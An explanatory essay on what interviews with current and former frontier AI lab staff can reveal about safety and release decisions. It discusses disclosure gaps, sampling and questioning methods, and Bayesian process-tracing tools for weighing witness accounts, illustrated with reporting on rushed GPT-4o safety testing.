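# What interviews with frontier AI lab staff can show about how safety decisions were made

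## Interviews with AI lab staff and why outsiders rely on them

Interviews with current and former employees are one of the main sources of public knowledge about how frontier labs make safety decisions. Frontier labs are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers, reporters, lawmakers and courts want to know why a lab released a system when it did, or why it loosened one of its own rules. The labs publish a good deal about their models but much less about the discussions behind these choices, so outsiders turn to people who took part in those discussions or worked near those who did.

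### What a governance decision is

A governance decision is a company's choice about safety rules, testing, release, pausing, or who has authority over any of these. The most familiar example is the release of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deployment, which makes a finished system available for use, from model release, which gives others access to the underlying model, either as downloadable parameters or through a programming interface. A company can also deploy a system only to its own staff. One launch may therefore involve separate decisions about in-house use, outside testers, a small group of customers and the general public. A former employee who recalls "the decision to release" could mean any of them.

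Labs also make governance decisions when they change a safety policy. Several have published policies that list the dangers they test for and describe what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A lab can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it changed its pledge to pause development.

Closing or breaking up a safety team is a governance decision too, even if no written rule changes, because it removes people who might have objected to a later release. Such teams can be short-lived. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied AI ethics staff at technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. They recruited anyone who had done the work within the previous three years, because layoffs and upheaval had already pushed many people out of these teams.

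### Why the records are mostly private

Decisions like these usually leave records made at the time, such as messages, memos, minutes or logs, but little of this reaches the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, counted seven that disclose the stages of a model's release and seven that disclose risk thresholds, such as the level of risk at which they would not release a model. Outsiders can learn from a published threshold which result ought to stop a launch, but not who read the result or whether anyone argued over it.

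Company safety frameworks are often vague about who is involved in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 percent for its reporting on its governance structure. The company committed to involving senior decision-makers throughout a three-stage process (plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide), but its framework gave too little detail on which bodies would take part.

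According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks now require companies to explain in a model report why they went ahead with a deployment. Not all such reporting is public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents, such as the "system cards" that accompany a model, from the private periodic reports required under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. It also notes that internal deployments face limited external oversight. Even a full statement of reasons gives only the company's settled position, and a reader cannot tell from it who disagreed or what the company nearly did instead.

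Outsiders also can't count on an investigation to make a lab's internal records public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company may not break any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. If no law was broken, a prosecutor has little reason to demand those records.

A case from state government suggests that better disclosure would not remove the need for interviews. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines how North Carolina drew up its AI policy, using public documents and interviews with nine people, five before the state released its roadmap and four after. The study included interviews because governance documents record what officials decided but rarely the limits under which they decided it. Outsiders studying a frontier lab usually lack the documents as well.

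### How researchers choose people and question them

An elite interview is an interview with someone chosen for their part in, or knowledge of, the events under study, whatever their rank. A mid-level engineer who ran the tests before a launch may be a better choice than a vice-president who read a summary of them.

Most studies of AI staff use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of questions but can reorder them, drop some and follow up on unexpected answers. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), a study of how practitioners measure whether a system stereotypes or demeans social groups, prints its full question list and notes that not every participant got the same questions in the same order. This flexibility helps when the interviewer does not know what the other person knows, but it makes the answers hard to count.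 In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with AI safety experts, McLean (2024) warns that respondents not counted as holding a view did not necessarily reject it, since the topic may never have come up in their interviews.

Researchers usually choose interviewees for what they are likely to know, which is called purposive sampling, because there is no public list of people who know about a given decision from which to sample at random. They often add snowball sampling, in which they ask each interviewee to suggest others. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experiences of AI bias, used both methods and stopped at nine participants on reaching saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. Snowball sampling helps researchers reach people they could not easily contact themselves, but people tend to recommend colleagues they know and trust,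 so the sample can stay within one circle of friends. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), an early study of researchers in universities and companies, named this as a possible source of bias.

### Three sources of staff accounts

Staff accounts reach the public mainly through academic studies, journalism and books, and sworn testimony, which differ in how the accounts are gathered and checked.

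In an academic study, an ethics board normally reviews the plan, the participants consent, and the researchers record and transcribe the conversations where they have permission. They then "code" the transcripts, or label passages by theme. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues asked staff at commercial AI labs how their companies involve the public in developing AI. The lead author began with 71 codes, reduced them to 56 and sorted these into six themes. Ahlawat and colleagues had two people code ten of their interviews and compare results until they agreed. This checks how researchers read a transcript. Even if both coders agree that an interviewee blamed the product team, the interviewee may be wrong about what the team did.

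Some studies do more to tie what people say to outside evidence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compared interviews about industry influence on regulation with press reports, academic research and other public material. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who deliberately attack language models to find their weaknesses, built its questions around datasets and articles the participants had published, to reduce "idealized recall". Both precautions help, but only where there is public material to compare with. Academic studies also usually promise anonymity, so readers cannot follow up with the speaker.

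Journalists start from an event and look for people who know about it. They agree with each source whether to speak on the record or withhold the source's name. A careful reporter looks for a second person to confirm the story, asks to see messages or documents, and asks the company to respond to the claims before publication. Editors, and sometimes lawyers, review the story. Book writers work in much the same way with more time, and may describe their sources in notes. This method suits questions about a single decision better than most academic designs do, but readers seldom see a transcript or learn how many people refused to talk.

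Sworn testimony comes from a legal dispute or an official inquiry. In a lawsuit, lawyers question witnesses under oath, either in a deposition before trial or in court, and a witness who knowingly lies about something important risks prosecution for perjury. The opposing side can cross-examine witnesses and confront them with internal emails, because each party can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. Witnesses testified about OpenAI in this way in Musk v. Altman (2026). Sworn testimony is limited because lawyers call the witnesses and raise the topics that help them win, so a matter of great interest to outsiders may never come up if the case does not depend on it.

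One person's account can pass through several of these channels, so a story that appears in a newspaper, then a complaint and then a courtroom may still rest on a single witness. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers whistleblowers in a range of industries, found that they tended to move towards more independent, outside bodies over time and that only 13 percent reported anonymously.

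### The published interview studies

The table lists studies of AI company staff and of experts on AI safety and governance. Two recent additions are small. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) combined a survey of commercial AI practitioners with ten interviews. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five.

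| Study | Year | Interviewed | Recruitment | Questions about | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2016 | 12 machine-learning researchers | Snowball sampling | Staying in or leaving academia; ties between universities and companies | Self-selection; not representative; anonymity prevents conclusions about particular workplaces |
| Groves and colleagues | 2023 | 12: nine lab practitioners, three outside experts | Direct invitations, existing contacts, snowball sampling | Purpose and methods of public participation; work culture | Some major labs missing; many interviewees already interested in the topic; worries about candour |
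| Ahlawat and colleagues | 2024 | 26 AI ethics staff from eight companies | LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups, snowball sampling | Daily practice and its effect on products | US staff only; legal and policy teams not targeted; causal questions left to later research |
| *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* | 2024 | 12 practitioners | Networks, social media, cold emails, snowball sampling | How they measure harms, and with which tools | Small sample; refusals and skipped questions because of confidentiality |
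| Wei and colleagues | 2024 | 17 interviews with AI policy experts | Expert lists, web searches, referrals | How industry influences US policy | Sample not random; US policy only; harmful corporate influence only |
| McLean | 2024 | 17 AI safety experts | Chosen for varied views and backgrounds, seniority and ease of contact | Forecasts, routes to catastrophe, the field's mistakes | Not representative; questions understood differently; delays before write-up |
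| *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* | 2025 | 10 practitioners, plus a survey | Through survey responses | How companies involve stakeholders | Hard to recruit experts for long sessions |
| *AI Security Priorities* | 2026 | 5 experts | Professional networks and outreach | Themes for a research agenda | Early scoping, not representative; notes only, no recordings |

The samples are small, and the number of interviews does not fully show how hard it is to gather this evidence. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and posted two broadcast messages. Twelve of the people they personally invited declined, a couple of them citing burnout, and three interviewees did not allow quotation.

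Many of the interviewees were also not close to the decisions that interest outsiders. Ahlawat and colleagues studied eight companies, mainly enterprise-software and social media firms. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. That was reasonable for a study of industry influence, but it means readers can learn little from the interviews about what happens inside a lab.

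Few of these studies examine how a company reached a particular decision. McLean's questions concern the future and the state of the field. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) drew on interviews with 24 experts, four of them from the corporate sector, mostly to get feedback on a policy analysis tool. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China about their daily work. The 2025 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included current and former researchers at frontier companies, but they were mostly about what interviewees expected to happen.

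In the study of representational harms, interviewers asked each participant to walk them through one example of measuring such harms from start to finish, including how they chose an approach. Researchers could ask a similar question of someone who took part in a release decision. But the study's interviewers began by asking participants to leave out confidential information, and at a frontier lab that could exclude most of what happened.

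Interviewees do occasionally describe particular decisions. One participant told Groves and colleagues that the team on a public consultation project was instructed to "go back and get a different answer". A participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that executives wanted to cut political content across a whole platform and that an integrity team cautioned against it. Both accounts are specific enough to be true or false, but neither includes a company's name or a date, so an outsider can't look for emails that would confirm or refute it.

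Interviewees' omissions are even harder to interpret. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed did not feel fully equipped to report on their own company's use of public participation. Groves and colleagues considered whether the interviewees were uncomfortable giving examples, knew of none, or worked at companies that did no such work. They judged it most likely that the companies did little, since most interviewees had come forward because they knew the subject. That inference is sensible, but interviews at a company that does nothing would read much like interviews at a company whose staff keep quiet. Anyone who asks why a lab released a model or closed a team faces the same problem, so it is unclear whether interviews can test claims about such decisions or only suggest them.

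## Which claims about a decision an interview can test

An interview can test a claim only if the claim implies something an interviewee could deny or fail to confirm. For example, it can test "The testers had the final model for one week before launch", because a tester could reply that they had it for three weeks, or that they only ever saw an earlier version. It can't test "The company takes safety seriously", because a lab's critics and defenders could agree on every event in its history and still disagree about the word "seriously".

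Process tracing uses the same idea. It tests an explanation of a single event by checking whether the steps it implies left the evidence they should have. *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods* (Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt, 2025) has evaluators set out the supposed process in detailed steps and base their interviews on them.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how this works at a frontier lab. The Washington Post investigated the launch in a story that the Sun Journal also carried. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post anonymously that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol was designed to prevent catastrophic harm. A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, also spoke anonymously. He said that the tests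 took a single week and that this was enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered for the company.

### Six kinds of claim

The table gives one example from that launch for each kind of claim. An account is "credible" here if the person giving it was in a position to know and probably would not have given it if it were false.

| Kind of claim | Example | One credible account can | Ten can | No number can |
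|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happened at least once | An employee complained about the shortened tests | Establish it, if the speaker made or heard the complaint | Guard against one person's lie or mistake | Rule it out, if the speakers could all have missed a complaint |
| It never happened | OpenAI skipped no required test | Refute it by naming a skipped test | Support it, if together they saw all the testing | Prove it, if some testing took place out of their sight |
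| Events came in a certain order | OpenAI sent out party invitations before testing began | Establish the order of two events the speaker saw | Piece together a sequence that no one person saw | Show, from the order alone, that one event caused the next |
| A view is common among staff | Most staff objected to the rush | Show that one person held it | Show that people in several teams held it | Give the share of staff who held it, if the speakers are volunteers |
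| The decision had a certain reason | Leaders kept the testing short to protect the launch date | Report the reason the leaders gave | Show whether they gave everyone the same reason | Exclude a motive that nobody disclosed |
| It would have gone otherwise | Alarming results would have stopped the launch of the new version | Establish that a plan for this existed | Show whether staff were ready to carry it out | Reveal for certain what the leaders would have done |

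A single witness is most useful for disproving a claim that something never happened. If a tester says "I told my manager we needed another week, and he refused", and this is true, then the claim that nobody objected is false. Even forty colleagues who remember no objection do not refute the tester's account, unless one of them can show that the tester is lying or mistaken.

Researchers therefore can't judge interview evidence by the number of interviews alone. In 2021 the journal *Gender & Society* warned contributors that it would scrutinize papers based only on interviews with fewer than 35 people. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, reject such thresholds for explaining a particular decision and tell researchers to choose people for their relevance to it. Their example is a pilot who survives a crash and tells investigators that he caused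 it on purpose. He was at the controls and the admission will seriously harm him, so interviews with passengers would add little evidence about who was responsible.

Claims of this kind can be refuted only if they are specific. Held claimed that something never happened when he said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but people could agree on every detail of the testing and still disagree about whether it had cut corners. The preparedness representative accepted that the work took one week but denied that the team had skimped on the tests. An interviewer would do better to ask whether OpenAI dropped or shortened any test that its own framework required, and which one.

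Claims about the order of events often look simpler than they are. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner 2022) describes two interviewees who disagreed about when Liberia adopted a new system for managing its Ebola response. One credited a visit by the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which records place around August 24, 2014. The other said a team from the agency had begun setting up the system in July, and records show that on August 10 the president appointed someone to run it. Widner suggests both may have been right, because something may have happened in between that made the president reconsider.

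A similar problem arises with the Post's report that OpenAI invited staff to a GPT-4o launch party before testing of the model began. The preparedness representative also described "dry runs" in the weeks before launch and an earlier version of the model that his team had already tested. The invitations may have come before or after testing began, depending on which of these counts as the start. An interviewer could ask a tester whether the invitation arrived before the final model did, and could check the date on the invitation.

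The Post also reported that "many employees" were dismayed at how OpenAI treated its testing protocol. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than "most staff objected". Suppose 300 people work on a launch, twelve of them volunteer for interviews and all twelve say they objected. If they are honest, at least twelve people objected. But they would give the same answers whether the other 288 objected or were content, so the interviews do not test the claim about most staff. Volunteers' answers alone could confirm it only if at least 151 people said they had objected. With fewer, a researcher would need to know a good deal about who did not volunteer and why.

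Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo accept that representative samples matter when an explanation depends on average opinion, but many explanations don't. Masullo wanted to know why some Colombian villages refused to cooperate with armed groups, so he looked for people who had been community leaders or residents when the villages made that choice. A random sample of current residents would have included people who arrived years later. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a lab launched a model on a certain day needs to interview the people who set the date more than a cross-section of the company.

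Interviews can test a claim about what would have happened only indirectly. The preparedness representative said that he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed in April to launch the earlier version if the tests turned up anything alarming. Murati could confirm or deny that conversation, and engineers could say whether the earlier version was ready to launch. The plan also weakens one anonymous source's complaint that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe, because the company could have held the same party for the earlier version. But confirming that the plan existed would not prove that the leaders would have followed it with the launch days away.

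### How the speaker came to know

A person can know about a decision because they were present, someone present told them, or they worked it out from what happened next. An interviewee often draws on all three within a few sentences.

Suppose a lab launches a model on schedule, and critics say the lab ignored a dangerous test result to beat a competitor. A safety researcher, a manager and an executive agree to be interviewed. The researcher, who ran the test, says the model gave more help with a dangerous task than the lab's rules allow, and that she reported this five days before launch. She concludes that "they ignored it", because she never got a reply and the launch went ahead.

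The manager knows the schedule. He says the executive fixed the date six weeks earlier and the plan left two days for reviewing test results. He also says the safety team had approved the launch, but when the interviewer asks how he knows, he says the executive told him. The executive says she read the researcher's report, decided that a new filter solved the problem and told the board so. The reason she gave the board for keeping the date was a promise to customers.

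The researcher knows first-hand that she gave a warning. Her claim that the lab ignored it is an inference, and the executive's account contradicts it. The manager and the executive both say that the safety team approved the launch, but they are not independent sources, because the manager's account comes from the executive. Only the executive might know first-hand whether the lab wanted to beat a competitor, and she did not mention it. A better question for the researcher now is whether anyone repeated her test with the filter on. If nobody did, the executive's reason for going ahead was weaker than she made it sound to the board.

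Even a senior person whose job covers the subject may not have been present for the decision. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give the example of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis. He took no part in the highest-level discussions about putting missiles in Cuba, and he learned of the missiles only after the United States had found them.

Widner recommends asking people how they learned the rationale for a decision, for instance from a colleague on the committee or from a briefing by the person who led it. The answer helps an interviewer decide how much weight to give the account. The account of the person closest to the events does not always deserve the most weight, since someone who joined late may have less of a reputation to protect and be less caught up in the group's thinking.

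The same questions apply to the GPT-4o story in the Sun Journal. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. His remark is evidence about how OpenAI worked while he was there, but he resigned in February, months before the launch, so he could not have watched the final tests of GPT-4o. The story describes its three anonymous sources as "familiar with the matter", which could mean people who ran the tests or people who only heard about them.

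Interviewing people in the order in which they acted can also help. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe Kaplan's study of how Colombian communities protected themselves from armed groups. He spoke to organised civilians first and former fighters afterwards, so he knew which protective campaigns to ask the fighters about and could notice what they left out. At a lab, this would mean starting with the people who ran the tests and ending with those who approved the launch.

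### When silence is evidence

"I never heard of an objection" is evidence that there was none only if the speaker would probably have heard of one, would remember it and would be willing to mention it. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Goldberg notes that a fan who has seen no news of a trade can reasonably conclude that the team still has its star player. But a friend of Goldberg's refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall had received little coverage, so not having heard about it was almost no evidence against it.

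Labs often restrict information to the people who need it, which puts many employees in the position of Goldberg's friend. An engineer who built the voice feature of a new model may have had no access to the channel where safety staff argued about test results. She would say "I never heard of an objection" whether there were none or twenty, so her answer is not evidence either way. Interviewing nine more engineers with the same access would not help. It would be far more useful to interview one person from each place where an objection could have surfaced.

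An interviewee's silence about a problem is evidence that it didn't happen only if they would probably have known about it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders. If a member says that no alarming result reached the group before a launch, that is evidence about the scorecard. But the same member might never find out that a tester had complained to a line manager about the schedule.

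"Nobody objected" can also mean that nobody spoke up in a meeting, which is different from everyone agreeing. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, disputes Goldberg's view that we may normally assume that a person who stays silent does not reject what was said. That assumption is especially risky in a meeting run by one's boss, because people who are subject to someone else's power, including employees, often hide what they think (Small and Cook 2021, *Using Interviews to Understand Why*). An interviewer, unlike someone reading the minutes, can ask a person in private whether they disagreed and said nothing.

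Sometimes the silence comes from the person accused. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that a source may stay silent because they can't say what they want people to believe without breaking a constraint, such as the need to be accurate. If a company would obviously like to deny something and does not, it may be unable to do so truthfully. The Post's story includes no denial from OpenAI that it sent the party invitations, which is slight evidence for the claim. The evidence would be stronger if readers could see everything OpenAI told the reporters and found no denial there. The inference fails if a lawyer has told the source to say nothing about the subject.

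### Stated reason, motive and cause

When outsiders ask why a lab made a decision, they may want to know what reason its leaders gave at the time, what actually motivated them, or what changed the outcome. Interviews are most reliable about the stated reason, less reliable about the motive, and least reliable about the cause.

The reason given for a decision at the time is the easiest to establish, because other people could witness someone giving it. If an executive told the board that a delay would break a promise to customers, several directors heard her say it, and minutes or slides may confirm it. Interviewees may still confuse that reason with an explanation they heard later, so the interviewer should ask when and where they first heard the reason they report.

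A motive is harder to establish because other people can't observe it. Small and Cook limit the term to considerations that a person reflected on before acting. In their example, an academic recommends that a journal reject a paper. The reviewer's report lists the paper's flaws, but the true motive may be the reviewer's own theoretical agenda. The reviewer may even have reached the recommendation by writing the report. An executive could likewise reach a decision to launch by drafting the memo that justifies it, and would then sincerely remember the memo's argument as her reason.

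People who are trying to be honest can still get their own motives wrong. They may forget, offer whatever sounds reasonable, describe a hasty choice as a careful one, or stop at the first sufficient motive that comes to mind. Small and Cook cite Hopper's study of divorce, in which interviewees kept largely to the same stories about what had happened in their marriages, with failings on both sides. When they explained their motives, they reduced that history to a one-sided position. This is a reason to trust a lab employee's account of what happened in a meeting more than their account of why they voted as they did.

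Interviews can provide some evidence of motives. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe Fairfield's research on a 2005 tax reform in Chile, which the right-wing opposition could have blocked. A right-wing deputy told her that his side had reluctantly accepted the reform to avoid harming its presidential candidates. He had little reason to invent this explanation. If a lab executive admitted to keeping a launch date because of a competitor, that would be stronger evidence than ten colleagues denying that competition affected the date. It would still be evidence only of that executive's motives, since others may have approved the launch for different reasons.

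A decision may have causes that nobody involved thought about. Small and Cook say that motives are at best proximate causes, which larger circumstances often shape. The people who spoke to the Post about GPT-4o blamed the launch date for the pressure on testers. The preparedness representative said that his team had planned to have "all systems go the moment we have the model", which suggests that the week of testing also depended on when the final model was ready. Because the launch date was fixed, a later model would have left less time for testing.

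Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo advise researchers to include questions about rival explanations, because an interviewer who asks only about the launch date will probably hear about nothing else. At a lab, the interviewer could ask when the final model was due, when it arrived and whether anyone proposed moving the launch. If the testers received the model on the day they expected it, the answers could rule out a late model as an explanation, but they would not prove why the test was short.

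## How much one account should change a belief

Suppose a lab employee says that the lab released a model even though its safety team had objected in writing. How much this should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the employee would be to say it if it were true, compared with if it were false. If the two are equally likely, the listener has no reason to change their mind.

Political scientists have worked out rules for this judgement as part of process tracing. Collier (2011) says in *Understanding Process Tracing* that recognising useful evidence depends on background knowledge. An outsider who hears that the safety team "signed the form" learns little without knowing whether the team could use the form to object.

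### Van Evera's four tests

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) sorts tests of an explanation by how certain and how unique its predictions are. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the explanation is right. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same thing. Certainty and uniqueness are matters of degree, and Van Evera names four combinations of them. The examples below all concern the claim that a lab released a model over its safety team's written objection.

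In a straw-in-the-wind test, the prediction is neither certain nor unique. An employee might say, "The safety team looked miserable all through launch week." People whose objection had just failed might well look miserable, but so might people who had worked three weekends in a row. Van Evera says that most predictions researchers work with are of this kind. Collier adds that several such results pointing the same way can be important evidence.

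A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in the state doesn't prove him guilty. Similarly, a lab's safety team could not have objected before a release it knew nothing about. If an employee says, correctly, "They only found out from the press release," the claim that the team objected beforehand is false. If the employee says, "They had the launch plan two weeks early," the claim could still be true, but the team may have read the plan and liked it.

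A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. An employee might say, "I was in the room when the chief executive read out the safety team's memo asking for a delay, and she said we would launch anyway." That would be hard to explain if the safety team hadn't objected. But if nobody remembers such a meeting, the claim that the team objected is only slightly weaker, because the team could have emailed its memo and received no answer.

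In a doubly decisive test, the prediction is both certain and unique. Van Evera's example is a bank security camera that films the robbers' faces, which can convict or clear a suspect. A lab might have a release form on which the safety team must tick "approve" or "object", and which nobody can alter later. An employee who says "I have the form in front of me, and they ticked 'object'" is describing evidence that could settle whether the team objected. Van Evera notes that such tests are rare.

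The same evidence can belong to different categories depending on what a researcher assumes. Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies with an odd knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun for the idea that he planned some harm if nobody would carry it for another purpose, but only a straw in the wind if it is merely unusual. Similarly, a memo headed "Concerns about the launch" is strong evidence of an objection if the lab's safety team writes one only when it wants a delay, but weak evidence if the team writes one before every launch.

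### From tests to likelihood ratios

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that researchers can do without the four categories, because how strongly evidence supports an explanation is a matter of degree. They recommend imagining a world in which the explanation is true, judging how surprising the evidence would be there, and doing the same for each rival explanation. The comparison gives a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true.

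Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A starting probability, or prior, of 0.30 is the same as odds of 3 to 7. If the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 6 to 7, which is a probability of 0.46.

*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) uses the same rule to combine statistics on many cases with evidence from inside single cases. Its supplement restates the four tests as pairs of probabilities. In a strict hoop test, the evidence must exist if the claim is true, and in a strict smoking-gun test, the evidence cannot exist if the claim is false. Real evidence seldom reaches these extremes, so the table uses invented probabilities close to them, starting from a prior of 0.30.

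| Test | Evidence | Its probability if the claim is true | Its probability if the claim is false | Belief if the evidence exists | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The safety team looked miserable | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | The team knew of the launch beforehand | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Smoking gun | The chief executive read out the team's memo and refused a delay | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
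| Doubly decisive | The team ticked "object" on the final form | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

These figures assume that the researcher knows for certain whether the evidence exists. After an interview, the researcher knows only that an employee said it does. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the evidence as "source S stated X", not as X itself. This limits how much even the most damning story can raise a belief. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an employee would tell the story of the memo when it was false, the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 10, because the probability of hearing the story when it is true cannot be higher than 1. The story could then raise a belief from 0.30 to 0.81 at most, while knowing for certain that the event happened would raise it to 0.98.

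A researcher can't avoid this by giving each source a fixed reliability score, since a source's reasons to lie depend on what happened. Fairfield and Charman imagine a presidential adviser who says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president made a strong appeal to the public. If that is true, the adviser has little reason to say anything else. If instead the chief of staff bribed members of Congress, the adviser has a strong reason to tell the same story. A lab executive who says that the safety team was happy with a launch is in a similar position.

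### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The claim is again that a lab released a model over its safety team's written objection, and a researcher starts by giving it a probability of 0.30. If the claim is true, a witness would report the objection with a probability of only 0.6, since she might not have heard of it or might not want to talk about it. If the claim is false, she would still report it with a probability of 0.1, because she might be mistaken or lying.

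In a hypothetical set of 100 launches about which the researcher knows equally little, the lab overrode a written objection in 30. The witness reports an override in 18 of those 30 and wrongly reports one in 7 of the other 70. Of her 25 reports, 18 are true, so one account raises the probability that the lab overrode an objection from 0.30 to 0.72.

Suppose another employee reports the objection from his own knowledge, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. His account is also six times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 18:7 to 108:7, a probability of 0.94.

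If he is only repeating what the first witness told him, the probability stays at 0.72. He would repeat her story whether it was true or not, so his account has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The result also changes if the witness has a grievance. Suppose she lost a promotion and would report an overruled objection with probability 0.4 even if there had been none. In the 70 launches without one, she makes 28 false reports, and in the rest she makes the same 18 true ones. Her account then raises the probability only to 0.39. But if she was content until launch week and furious afterwards, the change in her mood is itself some evidence that something went wrong.

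The same numbers apply if the original witness, who has no grievance, talks about the launch and mentions no objection. She would mention none in 12 of the 30 launches where the claim is true and in 63 of the 70 where it is false. The probability therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.16, a smaller change than if she had reported an objection.

A likelihood ratio of 6 is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound, on which a ratio of 10 to 1 is 10 decibels and 100 to 1 is 20. They suggest calling evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1. The witness's account provides about 8, so it would take four independent witnesses as good as her to pass 30. Fairfield and Charman also apply the scale to a published example of a smoking gun, in which the evidence had a probability of 0.2 if the explanation was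 true and 0.05 if it was false. That ratio is only 4 to 1, or 6 decibels, which they consider too weak to call a smoking gun.

What a researcher should believe after hearing an account depends on the prior as well as the witness. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter from a later book by Humphreys and Jacobs, illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 100 and a test that is right 99 percent of the time. If 10,000 people take the test, 99 ill people and 99 healthy people test positive, so a positive result means only a 50 percent chance of illness. Suppose the witness makes a much more surprising accusation, such as that the lab forged its test results, and the researcher's prior is 0.01. If her account is again six times as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, it raises the probability only to 0.06.

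### Why ten interviews can be worth one

Several interviewees may be passing on one person's story. Suppose five employees report the objection. With the probabilities in the example, the researcher should be more than 99.9 percent sure if each employee knows of it independently, but still 72 percent sure if four of them heard about it from the fifth. A reader who knows only that "five employees" confirmed the story cannot tell which figure applies.

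Sources are independent if their accounts do not derive from one another or from a common third person. Many pairs of sources are only partly independent. An engineer may have seen an angry message from the safety team but learned only from a colleague that it was a formal objection. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new account in light of those already counted. After hearing the colleague, the researcher might expect the engineer to confirm the story with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the engineer's account is then 2, and the researcher raises the probability that the story is true from 0.72 to 0.84 instead of 0.94.

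People can draw on the same source without having met. Fairfield and Charman describe a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December, then finds a similar one in a newspaper from the previous May, which the informant may have read. Former lab employees also read press coverage of their old employer, and those recruited by snowball sampling may have discussed the launch with one another.

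Whether two accounts are independent can also depend on what happened. Suppose two witnesses say that the safety team objected in a memo, and both give the same date and author. If the team did object, each witness could be describing the memo from memory. If it did not, they are unlikely to have invented the same details unless they talked to each other or heard the story from the same source. Their agreement is strong evidence of the objection only if the researcher has good reason to think they did neither.

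When several sources have probably shaped one another's views, a researcher can count them as one. Fairfield and Charman do this in their analysis of Chile's 2005 tax reform, when the right-wing opposition gave up a tax break it could have defended. A finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the opposition had trapped itself by complaining about inequality during the election campaign. Fairfield and Charman assume that the two had talked a good deal about the reform, so they treat the interviews as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 10 to 1. They don't set the ratio higher because the story flattered the government, which gave both men a reason to tell it even if it was wrong.

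### Accounts that deserve more weight

An account against interest, such as the crashed pilot's confession, harms the person who gives it, so it is unlikely to be a lie. Suppose the executive who approved the launch is asked whether anyone objected. If someone did, the chance that she admits it may be only 0.2. If no one did, the chance that she says someone did might be 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 20, so hearing her admit it raises the probability that there was an objection from 0.30 to 0.90. Her admission is stronger evidence than the original witness's report, even though the witness was three times as likely to reveal a real objection.

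Her denial would be much weaker evidence. If she would deny the objection with probability 0.7 when it happened and 0.9 when it did not, a denial lowers the probability that it happened only from 0.30 to 0.25. An interviewer should also check that an admission is against the speaker's interest. An executive who has since founded a rival company may gain by saying that safety was weak at the old one.

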